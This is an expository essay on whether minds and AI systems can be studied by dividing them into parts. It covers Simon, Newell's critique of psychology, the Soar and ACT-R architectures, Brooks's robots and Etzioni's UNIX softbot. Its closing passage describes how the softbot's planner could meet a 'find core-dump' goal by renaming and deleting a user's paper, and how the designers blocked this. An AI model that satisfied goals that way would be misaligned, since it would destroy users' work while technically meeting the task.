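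The distortion claim is at its strongest when it asserts dependence of this sort. Heavy traffic between two functions isn't enough to establish it, since an experimenter can in principle imitate the traffic. (In practice, imitating it well may mean building most of the rest of the system, which is no small concession to the holists.)

### Assuming separability first

Researchers rarely know at the start which sort of system they have, and often don't notice that they have assumed an answer. *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) gives the example of economists who study one country and pay only secondary attention to the rest of the world. Bechtel and Richardson say that scientists can judge whether a system is decomposable only after building a model that assumes it is, by seeing how closely the model matches the system.

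They still think it is a sensible way to begin, because people are very bad at reasoning about more than a few interacting variables, and interactions sharply increase the number of variables. They use an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. If ten genes with two variants each are inherited independently, ten numbers describe a population's genetic make-up. If the genes tend to be inherited together, the description may need 1,023. Demographers face a similar problem. Rogers (1976), in *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, imagines a demographer who has to forecast the population of 265 American metropolitan areas by age group, a task beyond the computers available to him. Rogers says that the conditions for merging variables without any error are almost never met in practice, but he studies them because they help a forecaster choose which variables to merge with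 the least error.

A model that wrongly assumes separability can also be informative when it fails. Biochemists in the early twentieth century treated the chemistry of the cell as a straight sequence of reactions. They then discovered that coenzymes, small molecules shared by many reactions, help adjust the breakdown of food to the work the cell is doing. A straight sequence could not account for that regulation. They learned how integrated the cell is partly because they had started with a definite model that left the integration out.

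When an attempt to divide a system into parts fails, the system may have no separable parts, or researchers may only have picked the wrong ones. In 1842 the chemist Justus Liebig published a complete scheme of animal nutrition, which he had inferred from the chemical composition of food and waste. He assumed that animals only break substances down, but Claude Bernard later showed that they also build them up. Biochemists kept dividing metabolism into separate reactions, but they chose better divisions. A holist who cites a disappointing decomposed programme in AI therefore has to show that other divisions would have failed too.

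These arguments justify decomposition as a first guess that researchers will check against the whole system. They are weaker support for AI's subfields, because a division of labour with its own conferences and test scores is much harder to abandon than a model of fermentation.

### Should evolution have produced separable minds?

Simon expected the first guess to be right more often than not because complex things form much faster when there are stable intermediate forms along the way, as in Hora's workshop. The complex things that have had time to form should therefore mostly consist of parts within parts. Brains evolved, so the argument should cover them too. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) went further and claimed that, under the usual conditions of mutation and selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others.

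His 1962 example of a safe helps explain why they might. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who can only test complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, he needs about 500. Natural selection gets similar feedback when a better eye helps an animal regardless of the state of its liver. If the best setting of each dial depended on the other nine, clicks from individual dials would not help the burglar.

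One weakness in applying this argument to minds is that a stable intermediate form can be a simpler whole rather than a part. Simon remarks that around 1900 the easiest way to tell a workman how to make a car would have been to tell him how to modify a wagon, which is already a complete vehicle. The ancestors of any intelligent animal were also complete animals, with some perception, memory and control of movement. So the argument favours working through stable stages, but it leaves open whether those stages should be separate faculties or simpler whole minds.

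The main objection is that once parts belong to a stable whole, they can specialise and adapt to one another, making the system less decomposable over time. Bechtel and Richardson attribute this objection to Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins. Baboons often forage in groups but can still forage alone, whereas some flowering plants can't reproduce without particular birds or insects, some of which feed on hardly anything else. Selection favours tight coupling whenever parts work better by exploiting each other's peculiarities. Engineers have found the same tendency in electronic circuits they bred by artificial selection.

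Simon's claim about speed supplies a partial answer, since tightly coupled organisms should be slower to improve and may lose out to more flexible rivals. The two pressures act in opposite directions, and neither argument settles which had more influence on the human brain. Finer division doesn't always speed up improvement, either. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), a simulation study of how firms design complex products, found that dividing a design into excessively small modules made it cycle without improving, as one would expect if each module's improvement kept disrupting the others. The study concerns products and organisations, but it is a useful warning that a system can also be divided too much.

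David Walton (2001), in *The Intellectual Roots of Simon's Views on Complexity and Computation*, argues that Simon developed his theory in the social sciences rather than in biology. This origin is also a reason for some caution about applying the theory to the brain. Departments in a firm are separable partly because managers drew boundaries that people could cope with, whereas nobody drew boundaries in the brain for that purpose.

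Simon acknowledged that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts might largely escape human observation and understanding, in which case the many nearly decomposable systems known to science would be a biased sample. He declined to settle whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only looks hierarchic because they miss the rest, though he thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth". He later defended psychology's separate experiments when Newell, his long-standing collaborator, complained that they were not adding up.

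## Do separate experiments on the mind add up to a theory of it?

Allen Newell commented on a set of psychology papers, which he thought were excellent, at a symposium at Carnegie Mellon University. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972; usually dated 1973) describes a calculation he considered doing on the blackboard. He would count the good papers that one of the speakers had written since getting a PhD and estimate how many more would follow before retirement. Even if psychology had all those future papers at once, he doubted that it would have a science of the mind.

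### Fifty-nine phenomena and twenty-four questions

In a few minutes, Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, leaving out any for which he didn't know of a follow-up study. For example, people can see at a glance how many dots are on a card if there are only a few, they mix up items that sound alike when holding them in short-term memory, and the moon looks larger to them near the horizon. He also listed 24 either-or questions that psychologists used to organise such findings, including nature or nurture, one memory system or two, and serial or parallel processing.

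Newell compared this way of working to Twenty Questions, a game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to work out what another is thinking of. Each answer rules out possibilities for good, so twenty answers are enough to pick one thing out of about a million (2²⁰). Newell thought that psychology's questions hardly ever got a final answer, and instead became less clear over the years until researchers grew tired of them or moved on.

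Newell's example was an experiment in which people hear three items in the left ear while hearing three different items in the right. They find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them in simultaneous pairs. In the 1950s Donald Broadbent explained this by the time it takes to switch attention between ears, and hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, an article in *Science* proposed instead that the order of reporting merely changes how long each item has to survive in a fading memory. Newell did not judge whether this was right, but he was confident that it wouldn't settle the issue. At the current rate, he expected another hundred phenomena and forty oppositions over the next thirty years, and he could not convince himself that they would add up to a theory.

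### The missing control structure

Newell's main explanation was that the same person can do the same task in several different ways. To predict what people will do, a psychologist has to know their goals, the task, and the fixed machinery of their minds. From these, the psychologist can work out the few methods they might use and design an experiment to find out which one they did use. But most experiments established only that the mind performs certain operations. They left out the *control structure*, which determines the order in which operations run and when they stop. In a programming language, addition and comparison are operations, while loops and "if" statements belong to the control structure.

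Suppose someone memorises four digits and then has to say whether a test digit was among them, and each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. If the person stops at the first match, finding a digit that was on the list takes 2.5 comparisons on average, or 100 milliseconds, and rejecting one that wasn't takes 160. If the person always checks all four, both answers take 160 milliseconds. The two procedures use the same operation and differ only in control. An experimenter who finds equal times might conclude that people always check the whole list. A critic can reply that people compare all four digits at once, and each comparison slows down as the list gets longer. Unless a theory limits which procedures a mind can run, someone can always propose another.

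Newell's own example was Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of human memory, which he thought deserved its influence. The model matched results from several tasks with some precision, but Atkinson and Shiffrin had to make up a separate control procedure for each task.

Averaging makes the problem worse when people use different methods. If ten people learn a pair of words, and each learns it suddenly, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on, the group's average score climbs smoothly from 10% to 100%, although nobody learned gradually. Newell said that averaging over methods produces garbage or, worse, "spurious regularity". One of the symposium's papers had narrowly avoided this. David Klahr had measured how much each extra dot adds to the time people take to say how many dots they see. At one stage of his analysis the figure was 66 milliseconds per dot, but it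 fell to 25 when he kept only one person's responses made without eye movements. Newell wondered whether even that figure came from a single method.

Newell argued that accurate measurements of the parts can still leave open how a mind uses them. This can happen even in a component system, whose parts behave much the same in isolation. His argument differs from the distortion claim, since he did not say that the laboratory had changed people's memory or eyesight. He called the phenomena real and hoped that psychologists would find twice as many in the next ten years.

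Newell also blamed the loose way in which psychologists combined their results. They kept a verbal conclusion about one of the oppositions and dropped most of the numbers and experimental conditions. Someone could therefore challenge a large theory with a single new finding, without accounting for the rest of the evidence. He wanted challengers to account for that evidence too.

### Three remedies

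The first remedy was to build complete processing models, programs that perform the experimental task. A flow diagram doesn't qualify because it can't be run. William Chase and Simon's work on how chess players remember positions came closest, since a simulation accompanied it, but Newell thought the simulation's control structure had little to do with human psychology. The only model of human control he knew of was the *production system*, in which each if-then rule can apply when its condition matches the contents of memory.

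Another remedy was to choose one complex task and explain all of it. Donald Dansereau had done something like this in a thesis on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. His model contained at least half a dozen unknown quantities, such as the time needed to move a number into or out of memory. He measured these in separate small experiments rather than adjusting them until the model matched people's multiplication times. This is still decomposition, but the whole task determined which parts he measured, and he could use it to check whether they fitted together. Newell suggested chess as a larger task to explain in this way.

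Finally, psychologists could keep their many small tasks but write one program to perform them all. Newell insisted that the program should also take in the instructions for each task. If a person rewrote the program for every experiment, the results would be no better integrated than before. He mentioned a program that could take a standard intelligence test as an alternative goal.

Newell exempted AI from his complaint. In that half of his working life, he said, he could see "the ingredients of accumulation". Winograd's program for talking about coloured blocks was a real advance on earlier language programs, robots were improving, and new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. AI might have been better placed simply because a program won't run without a control structure. But in the same period McCarthy complained about programs that came with no explanation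 of why they worked, and the progress Newell described was mostly within subfields.

### Simon's answer

Six years later, at another Carnegie symposium, Simon answered with a paper called "How to Win at Twenty Questions with Nature". He said that several of the papers presented there showed a way to win.

A lecture that he gave in 1991 contains a good example of separate experiments adding up. Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, combines three measurements. People can hold material in short-term memory for about two seconds without rehearsing it. They need about 300 milliseconds to retrieve a familiar *chunk*, such as a known word or phrase, from long-term memory, and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. If people have to get through the whole list before it fades, the longest list they can remember satisfies

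300C + 80S = 2,000

where C is the number of chunks and S the number of syllables. For one-syllable words this gives 2,000 ÷ 380, or about 5.3 words. For three-syllable words it gives 2,000 ÷ 540, or about 3.7. Psychologists can check these predictions with an ordinary recall test, and no number in the formula is left over for them to adjust afterwards.

Dansereau's thesis had used the same approach, which answers part of Newell's complaint. Small experiments can combine if they produce numbers instead of deciding between two opposing ideas. But the formula applies only if people remember the list by repeating it to themselves, and not if they picture the words, so a psychologist still has to know which method people are using.

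In the same lecture Simon made a more general case for dividing the work. He relied partly on near-decomposability, arguing that theories of slow social change need only the aggregate results of individual thinking. He also argued that a psychologist can study how an expert performs and leave for later how the expert learned. He preferred "models of middle range", each of which covers a family of tasks such as learning word lists or solving puzzles. He thought unified theories were better understood as "unified theories of the control of cognition", because they try to show that one control structure can handle everything and don't replace theories of the components. He pointed out that even physics contains hundreds of pages of theory about specific phenomena, which a few general theories hold together rather shakily.

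The two men's views were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both wanted running programs, and both distrusted averages across people. Simon accepted that a common control structure was worth looking for, but expected most of psychology to lie outside it.

### Soar

Newell had ended his paper by wondering whether psychologists might reach the essential structure of the mind by 1992, when he expected to retire, if they all carried on as they were. He died in July of that year, after spending his last decade on the third of his remedies. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, recalls that his friend came to think psychology already had enough results to determine much of the mind's structure, and that new experiments would be useful only with a broad theory to guide them. Newell's *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* puts the earlier complaint more cheerfully, saying that cognitive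 science had produced a huge number of good regularities and many small theories, and now urgently needed to integrate them.

*Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which grew out of lectures at Harvard in 1987, offered the architecture Soar as a "candidate" for such a theory. Soar is a production system that works in repeated decision cycles. In each cycle, every rule whose condition matches the current situation fires. The rules propose possible next steps, called operators, and preferences among them. If one operator comes out ahead, Soar carries it out. If there is no operator, or the preferences don't settle the choice between several, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It then sets up a subgoal of resolving the impasse and works on that in the same way.

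Suppose Soar controls a robot that has to clear a table where a cup stands on a plate. One rule proposes lifting the cup and another proposes lifting the plate. No rule ranks them, so Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Under this subgoal, Soar simulates both moves and finds that lifting the plate would tip over the cup. This produces a preference for lifting the cup, and the main task can continue.

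Soar learns from the episode by *chunking*. It traces which features of the situation led to the result and stores them as the condition of a new rule: if a cup is standing on a plate and both have to go, lift the cup first. The next time, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. According to *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, people solving problems form a new chunk about every two seconds. Chunking also reproduced the power law of practice, by which each doubling of practice cuts the time a task takes by roughly the same proportion.

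In the version of Soar that Newell described, chunking was the only way of learning, so a single mechanism had to account for everything from arithmetic to remembering a face. Later versions added learning from rewards and separate memories for facts and past events.

The unified theories also started narrowly. Simon notes that each grew from one core activity and then spread to others. Soar began with problem solving, and ACT\*, a theory by the psychologist John Anderson, began with memory for meanings. Newell seems to have expected variety, because he wrote that "there must be many unified theories" on the way to a true one.

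### ACT-R and the Newell test

Anderson's theory developed into ACT-R, the other leading architecture. By 2003 it had modules for vision, hearing, hand movements, speech, memory for facts, and the current goal. Each module holds a small amount of information in a buffer, and ACT-R's if-then rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. The modules work in parallel, but only one rule can fire at a time, which creates a bottleneck whenever the modules need to be coordinated.

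ACT-R uses numerical values to select facts and rules. Each fact in memory has a level of activation, which rises when the system uses the fact often or has used it recently, and the system retrieves the most active matching fact. Each rule has a utility, which ACT-R estimates from how often the rule has led to success and how much effort it took. Niels Taatgen used both mechanisms to model how children learn English past tenses. At first the model either recalls a past tense it has encountered or copies the pattern of another verb. The copying gradually turns into a general rule, "add -ed", and the model starts producing errors such as "gived". As it encounters "gave" more often, it begins to recall that form instead of applying the rule. Children go through the same sequence. Other ACT-R models use the same mechanisms for mental arithmetic.

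The architecture also excludes some methods, as Newell had wanted. Because its timings are fixed, a model cannot see a light and press a button in less than 100 milliseconds. A model also cannot add and multiply simultaneously as fast as it can do either alone.

ACT-R's history bears on whether researchers can add functions to a theory late. For years the theory dealt with thought and memory and largely ignored perception and movement. When researchers became interested in precise timing, they added both as modules, taking much of the design from another architecture called EPIC. The theory of thought survived the addition, which is some evidence against the strongest versions of the distortion claim. It was not a very severe test, though, because the visual module modelled where attention goes but not how people recognise objects such as cups.

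Newell had twice listed 13 things that a theory of the mind should explain. In 2003, Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere condensed the two lists to 12 criteria, which they called the Newell test, and graded ACT-R and *connectionism* against them. Connectionism models the mind as networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections.

| What the theory should explain | Connectionism | ACT-R |
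|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Performance at human speed | Worse | Best |
| Behaviour that serves the person's needs | Better | Better |
| Use of vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with the unexpected | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
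| Development in childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realisation in the brain | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's strengths and weaknesses only against one another, so they don't show which theory did better on a given criterion. Every theory had to receive one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst". Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades to their own theory, ACT-R, alone. After reviewers persuaded them to include a rival, they felt it would be wrong to grade ACT-R against it.

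The table is more useful as a guide to what each group should work on next than as evidence that either had a unified theory. Anderson and Lebiere acknowledged that each connectionist model tended to perform a single task, so connectionism's grades describe a family of separate programs. ACT-R has a milder form of the same problem. Its architecture stays the same across tasks, but researchers usually write the starting rules and facts for each task by hand, whereas Newell had asked for one program that could take the instructions itself.

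### Details that no experiment tests

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had already raised a more basic objection in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They thought that Newell had not dealt with the difficulties that defeated psychology's grand theories of the 1930s, or with a newer one they called "irrelevant specification". A programmer has to settle every detail before a program will run, including many that the psychological theory leaves open. In the example of the cup and plate, the programmer has to decide which move Soar simulates first and how it represents one object standing on another. If the robot's decision times then match a person's, it is hard to tell which of these choices produced the match.

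This objection is awkward for Newell because it follows from his own remedy. He asked for complete programs so that critics could no longer invent a new control structure for every result, but a complete program includes details that nobody has tested. Cooper and Shallice did not rule out unified theories, but they said that such theories needed rigorous testing and extreme care about method, and that Soar failed on both counts. In their view, it was poorly specified and did not hold up against the evidence as a unified theory.

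Newell's paper had already suggested the best reply, which is that a large and varied set of tasks could reveal how people organise control, because each way of organising it leads to different predictions about time and memory load. A detail that makes no difference in one experiment may matter in another, and a fixed architecture must keep it the same in both. This defence works for the parts that stay fixed, but it is much weaker for rules that a researcher writes for one task and never uses again.

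Simon had offered a statistical version of the reply. A program's author makes many free choices, but a recording of someone thinking aloud contains a great many data points, and confidence in the program should grow with the ratio of data points to free choices. He admitted that nobody had a standard way of calculating this. Counting data points is also not quite enough, because even a thousand response times can't be used to test a detail of the program that doesn't affect response times.

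Newell also argued that people should not expect one failed prediction to refute an architecture. He cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists work in long research programmes. They protect a few core assumptions, revise the others when predictions fail, and make progress if the revisions lead to new discoveries. Cooper took up this defence in *Cognitive architectures as Lakatosian research programs* (2006). He pointed out that Newell had never shown that Soar developed in this way, then traced the histories of Soar and ACT-R and found both "broadly Lakatosian". A year later, *The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (2007) described Soar as following Lakatos's principles only loosely. The two verdicts are compatible, but they are not a strong endorsement. *Computational and Explanatory Power of Cognitive Architectures* (2009) extended Cooper's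 analysis and found that ACT-R did worse than one might expect, both in the range of results it had accounted for and in how well it explained them.

### A common model

By then there were several unified theories, and they sometimes used the same word for different things. In ACT-R a chunk is a fact in memory, while in Soar it is a learned rule. In 2017 researchers from several groups met to work out what their architectures had in common, and the result became known as the Common Model of Cognition. It has a working memory that connects perception, movement, a long-term memory for facts and a long-term memory for skills, and it selects one action at a time in a rapid cycle.

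The Common Model describes how these parts connect but doesn't specify the equations that govern each of them. Many existing models are consistent with it. This may not mean that independent groups have converged on the truth, because a loose description is easy to satisfy and the groups were not very independent. Soar's programming language came out of the production systems that Newell developed at Carnegie Mellon, and Anderson, whose theory also uses if-then rules, has worked there since 1978.

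The Common Model, which came out of the most deliberately unified programme in psychology, also divides the mind into modules connected by interfaces.

Testing the more detailed theories is still a research problem. In *Deriving critical tests of ACT-R using systems factorial technology*, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues credit architectures with bringing together findings from many areas and preventing "research silos". They are looking for critical tests, meaning experiments whose results ACT-R could not fit by adjusting its parameters. In systems factorial technology, psychologists speed up or slow down separate parts of a task and examine the pattern of response times. They use it to find out whether people process things one after another or all at once, and whether they stop as soon as they have an answer. Both questions were on Newell's list of 24.

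## Should builders begin with simple but complete agents?

Newell's remedies for psychology all kept human thinking as the subject. Nobody could model all of human cognition, so AI researchers modelled pieces of it, such as playing chess or answering questions about a story. In *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) pointed out that they could also make the problem smaller by modelling the whole of a much simpler creature.

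Dennett would have accepted a model of an imaginary creature, such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana, as long as somebody also worked out the surroundings it had to cope with. Real iguanas have peculiarities that would distract a modeller. The model would have to do all its own sensing, deciding and acting, so nobody could leave a difficulty to a colleague's module. Dennett later thought a real animal might do. In *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, a commentary on research into how toads catch prey, Dennett (1987) wrote that the toad might be the first creature whose whole brain was within the reach of science.

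Dennett did not build an iguana, but by then Rodney Brooks had been building something like one at MIT for about two years.

### The engineers in the passenger cabin

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, finished in 1987 and published in a journal in 1991, Brooks argued that nobody yet understood human intelligence well enough to know where to divide it. He thought that even researchers who had the right pieces wouldn't know the right interfaces between them until they had a lot of practice on simpler intelligences.

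In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) described many of an agent's actions as "quite separable". He objected that AI had taken its divisions from introspection, which leads people to believe that they perceive first, then reason, then act. This objection is about what researchers know, so it differs from the claim that isolating a function distorts it.

He also thought that the usual way of working hid the mistake. One researcher might write a planner, assuming that a vision system will supply a list of every object in the room and its exact position. Another might write a vision system that supplies a list of edges. Both can report good results, because each has chosen the inputs and outputs of their own module. Nobody finds out that the two don't fit until somebody builds the entire chain from camera to wheels, and until then nothing forces either researcher to make realistic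 assumptions.

Brooks illustrated this with a story about engineers of the 1890s who want to build a flying machine. A time machine puts them in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours in the 1980s. They go home encouraged and start copying what they saw, including the reclining seats and the double windows. The project is too big for one group, so they split into specialist groups that rarely talk to each other. The seat specialists use solid steel because they assume an aeroplane that large has no trouble with weight. The engineers all abandon aerodynamics because none of the other passengers knew anything about it.

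The passengers stand for introspection, and aerodynamics stands for perception and movement, which people manage without knowing how. The story assumes what Brooks had to prove. Readers already know that seats don't make a plane fly, but researchers disagreed about whether planning and reasoning are equally incidental to intelligence.

Brooks's example of MYCIN is more useful as evidence. MYCIN was a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections by applying several hundred rules to the answers a doctor typed in. Brooks remarked that if a doctor told it that a patient's aorta had ruptured and was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause. The program had no information about what a human body is or what can plausibly happen to one. The doctor had already done the part that takes understanding by looking at the patient, deciding that the case was suitable for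 MYCIN and summarising the patient's condition in a few typed facts.

MYCIN's makers could answer that they always expected a doctor to be there. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists rated the program's treatment plans for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty. The example is consistent with MYCIN being a good tool, but it shows that adding more rules of the same kind would not have turned it into a doctor, because the missing work lay outside the module.

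Early mobile robots are another example. Shakey and its successors built a model of their surroundings, planned a route inside the model, and then moved. Their makers simplified the problem by keeping the surroundings almost completely still, assuming they could deal with movement later. Little moved around the Stanford Cart, a robot of the 1970s, except the sun, but the shifting shadows made its estimate of its own position so inaccurate that it failed. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of these systems to a world full of moving things.

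### Dividing by activity

Brooks called the usual approach decomposition by function. The modules are perception, modelling, planning and so on, and useful behaviour such as avoiding a chair appears only when they all work together. In his alternative, decomposition by activity, each module handles an activity, such as avoiding things, wandering about or heading for a distant place, and has its own connection from sensors to motors. Brooks called these modules layers and their arrangement the *subsumption architecture*. If the robot seems to perceive or plan, it does so through the layers' combined activity rather than through any single component.

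This is still a fairly drastic decomposition, since the layers exchange very little. Its advantage is that a builder can finish one layer, test the robot in a real office and debug it before adding the next. The builder has a working robot at every stage, just as the workman in Simon's example has a working vehicle at every stage of turning a wagon into a car.

Allen, the first of the robots, had an obstacle-avoiding layer underneath and a goal-seeking layer on top. The obstacle layer took readings from a ring of sonar sensors and treated each nearby object as though it pushed the robot away. It added up the pushes and drove the robot in the resulting direction. A separate check stopped the wheels if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen would stand in a room until somebody walked up to it, then move away.

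This simplified example of what the goal layer added uses invented numbers, with directions written as (rightward, forward). The goal is straight ahead, so the goal layer's pull is (0, 1). The obstacle layer responds to a chair ahead and to the left with a push of (0.5, −0.5), which is right and back. The goal layer reads this push, adds its own pull and gets (0.5, 0.5), a diagonal course that passes the chair on the right. It sends that heading to the motors in place of the obstacle layer's command, which would have backed the robot away. Brooks called this replacement *suppression*. Once the robot passes the chair, the push falls to zero and the goal layer corrects for the detour.

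The obstacle layer contains nothing about goals and doesn't change when the goal layer is added. Suppression also lapses if no new messages come, so a robot whose goal layer breaks down goes back to avoiding obstacles. But the goal layer depends heavily on the obstacle layer, and its builder had to know exactly what it could read and override there. Brooks still had interfaces, but he had made sure that one side of each new one already worked in a real building.

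### Herbert's soda cans

Herbert, a robot built by Jonathan Connell in Brooks's laboratory, took the idea further. It wandered around looking for soda cans, picked one up and returned with it to its starting point. Its modules sent each other no messages, and none stored anything for longer than three seconds.

They coordinated through the world instead. The can-finding module steered the robot until its arm faced a can, but did not send the arm a signal. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to reach. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could put a can into Herbert's hand, and the robot would retract its arm and take the can home as if it had found it. To get home, it followed fixed rules for which way to turn at each doorway, switching to these rules when its fingers were a can's width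 apart.

Herbert neither planned a path nor built a map, although it appeared to do both. Brooks took this as a warning that people readily credit a machine with inner workings it doesn't have. The warning applies to cleverer machines too.

Herbert's test record is less impressive than its design. The robot found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours, but Brooks reports the whole task only as a single final demonstration. The main obstacle was an ordinary hardware fault, as the robot's chips worked loose from their sockets after an average of no more than 15 minutes. Still, the best-known demonstration of complete agents was tested mostly one ability at a time.

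Brooks said that nobody could yet claim his approach would extend to arbitrarily complex systems, and that the same was true of symbolic AI. His group's first six-legged walker had 12 motors and 20 sensors. The key to programming it was to divide these into subsystems that interacted as little as possible, as Simon would have advised. As the group added layers to its robots, the interactions grew more complicated. The group had to introduce a way of switching whole pieces of the network on and off, and then a system of artificial hormones modelled on the lobster's.

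Learning was the bigger obstacle. One walking robot learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, after about 20 trials per leg. But the legs' separate behaviours were already built in, and the robot learned only when to use them. No robot in the laboratory learned an entirely new behaviour, and an attempt to produce new ones by simulated evolution failed. A person therefore had to design every layer, knowing how it would affect all the earlier ones. Brooks didn't expect a program to derive a behaviour from a task description any time soon.

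He also listed the open problems under three headings (single behaviours, several behaviours in one robot, and groups of robots) and recommended them as subfields in which researchers could specialise.

### What a creature can't do without concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh answered Brooks in the same journal volume with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He asked whether people carry out 97% of their activities without using concepts, by means they share with insects. He used "concept" in a fairly demanding sense, in which a creature that has the concept *red* can recognise that apples and paint share a property and can consider whether something else might have it too.

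Kirsh thought that creatures without concepts could do a surprising amount, and gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle. Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so a player with a trained eye can finish the puzzle without thinking ahead. Layers like Brooks's could in principle handle any task where the immediate surroundings determine what to do in this way.

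Pouring and stirring tea are like the jigsaw, but making tea for guests first requires working out how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to load the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. None of this is visible in the kitchen. Kirsh argued that the same difficulty arises whenever an action depends on the future, on what other people will do, or on advice. For example, a friend's directions aren't tied to the listener's current view, so the listener has to translate them.

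He also expected trouble with learning. If a robot picks up cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle, its skill is no use for coffee cups. To notice that a can and a cup are alike, it needs a description that leaves out most of what its sensors detect. If it has no such description, the engineers have to add another layer for cups.

Brooks objected when critics said he allowed no representation at all. He rejected central symbolic models but accepted that a layer might keep a partial model of whatever was relevant to it. His best evidence was Toto, a robot by Maja Mataric that mapped the offices it wandered through. Toto assigned each landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a small piece of its control network and linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark's piece. The activation spread along the links,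 adding up distances, until it reached the piece for Toto's current position, where it indicated which way to go. Toto could therefore plan a route and predict the next landmark without a central process reading the map. Brooks also claims more generally in *New Approaches to Robotics* that robots of this kind had representations, expectations, plans and goals.

Toto is good evidence that such robots can do more than react. But it only partly answers Kirsh, whose test was whether a creature can recombine what it represents. Toto could use a corridor to get somewhere, but it could not consider what would follow if the corridor were closed tomorrow, or apply what it had learned about corridors to anything else.

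Kirsh also did not insist on symbols. He allowed that a computer might have concepts without passing around anything an engineer could recognise as a concept. A large neural network that follows written instructions and handles unfamiliar objects would satisfy him without vindicating the symbolic AI that Brooks was attacking.

### From insects to a humanoid

In 1993 Brooks's group moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid called Cog, which had a torso, a head, arms and cameras for eyes. Dennett joined the project as its philosopher. The engineering goal was to build a prototype of a general-purpose robot, and the scientific goal was to understand human cognition. This was a big jump for Brooks, who had recommended practising on simpler intelligences and had described human-level intelligence in *Intelligence Without Representation* as something to approach step by step.

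The method changed along with the robot. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) wanted machines that perform many different tasks reasonably well, as people do, instead of mastering one. They organised the work around development, social interaction, embodiment and integration. Cog was to acquire abilities roughly as an infant does, each preparing for the next, with help from people. Brooks's *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* describes a later stage, funded by the Pentagon's research agency from 1999, in which the group studied how a teacher can tell from a learner's expressions and posture when to slow down or speed up. This is close to Kirsh's problem of taking advice, though it deals more with the cues that regulate a lesson than with the lesson's content.

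Cog learned to point at things it was looking at, and it could turn a crank and keep a Slinky moving between its hands. These were separate experiments, mostly for separate theses, and Cog never became a general-purpose robot. In *Humanoid Robots*, Adams, Breazeal and colleagues present the project as a tool for exploring theories of human intelligence, which is a more attainable aim than building a general-purpose robot. Researchers in the laboratory's holistic programme had divided the work much as the subfields had, although they shared a robot.

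Simple layers did better as a product. In 1990 Brooks founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built the six-legged walker. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, had no map. It spiralled outwards, followed walls and turned away at varying angles when it bumped into something. Vacuuming suits this approach, as jigsaws do, because cleaning one patch never makes another harder to clean, and a robot that misses a spot will probably come across it later. But even on such a forgiving task, mapping proved worthwhile. In 2015 the company released a model that used a camera to map the house, so that it could clean in rows and resume where it had left off after recharging.

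Later robots also used mixed designs, which Brooks opposed. By 1991 other roboticists were putting conventional planners on top of fast reactive layers. He thought this only postponed the planner's failures, and he denied a rumour that he privately agreed with the mixed approach and was exaggerating for effect. He expected his own approach to cover everything, including human intelligence, though he called that an empirical question. The recent household robots that combine a slow tier for language and planning with a fast one for balance are much nearer to the compromise he rejected, but they keep his idea that the fast parts should run continuously without waiting for the planner.

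### Complete agents without bodies

Oren Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argued that the agents need not be robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment. It is large, changes while the agent is working, and was not designed to make AI programs look successful. Experiments there are inexpensive, and researchers do not have to work on seeing and moving, which Etzioni considered a distraction from the core of AI.

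He and his students built such an agent for UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. They called it a softbot, short for software robot, and named it Rodney. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) explains that Rodney sensed its environment through commands that list files or report the current directory, and acted on it through commands that move or compress files. A user could ask it to compress large files every midnight if nobody had changed them for a week, or to display any new bulletin-board message that mentioned a bicycle.

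Rodney could never have complete information about its environment, because no program has the name of every file on every connected machine. So it alternated between planning and looking, which produced problems that a planner with perfect information avoids. Suppose its goal is to find a file called "core-dump" and delete it. A planner that only has to make the statement "this file is called core-dump" true can rename somebody's unfinished paper and then delete that. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by marking some goals as things to find out, which Rodney had to achieve without changing the facts in question.

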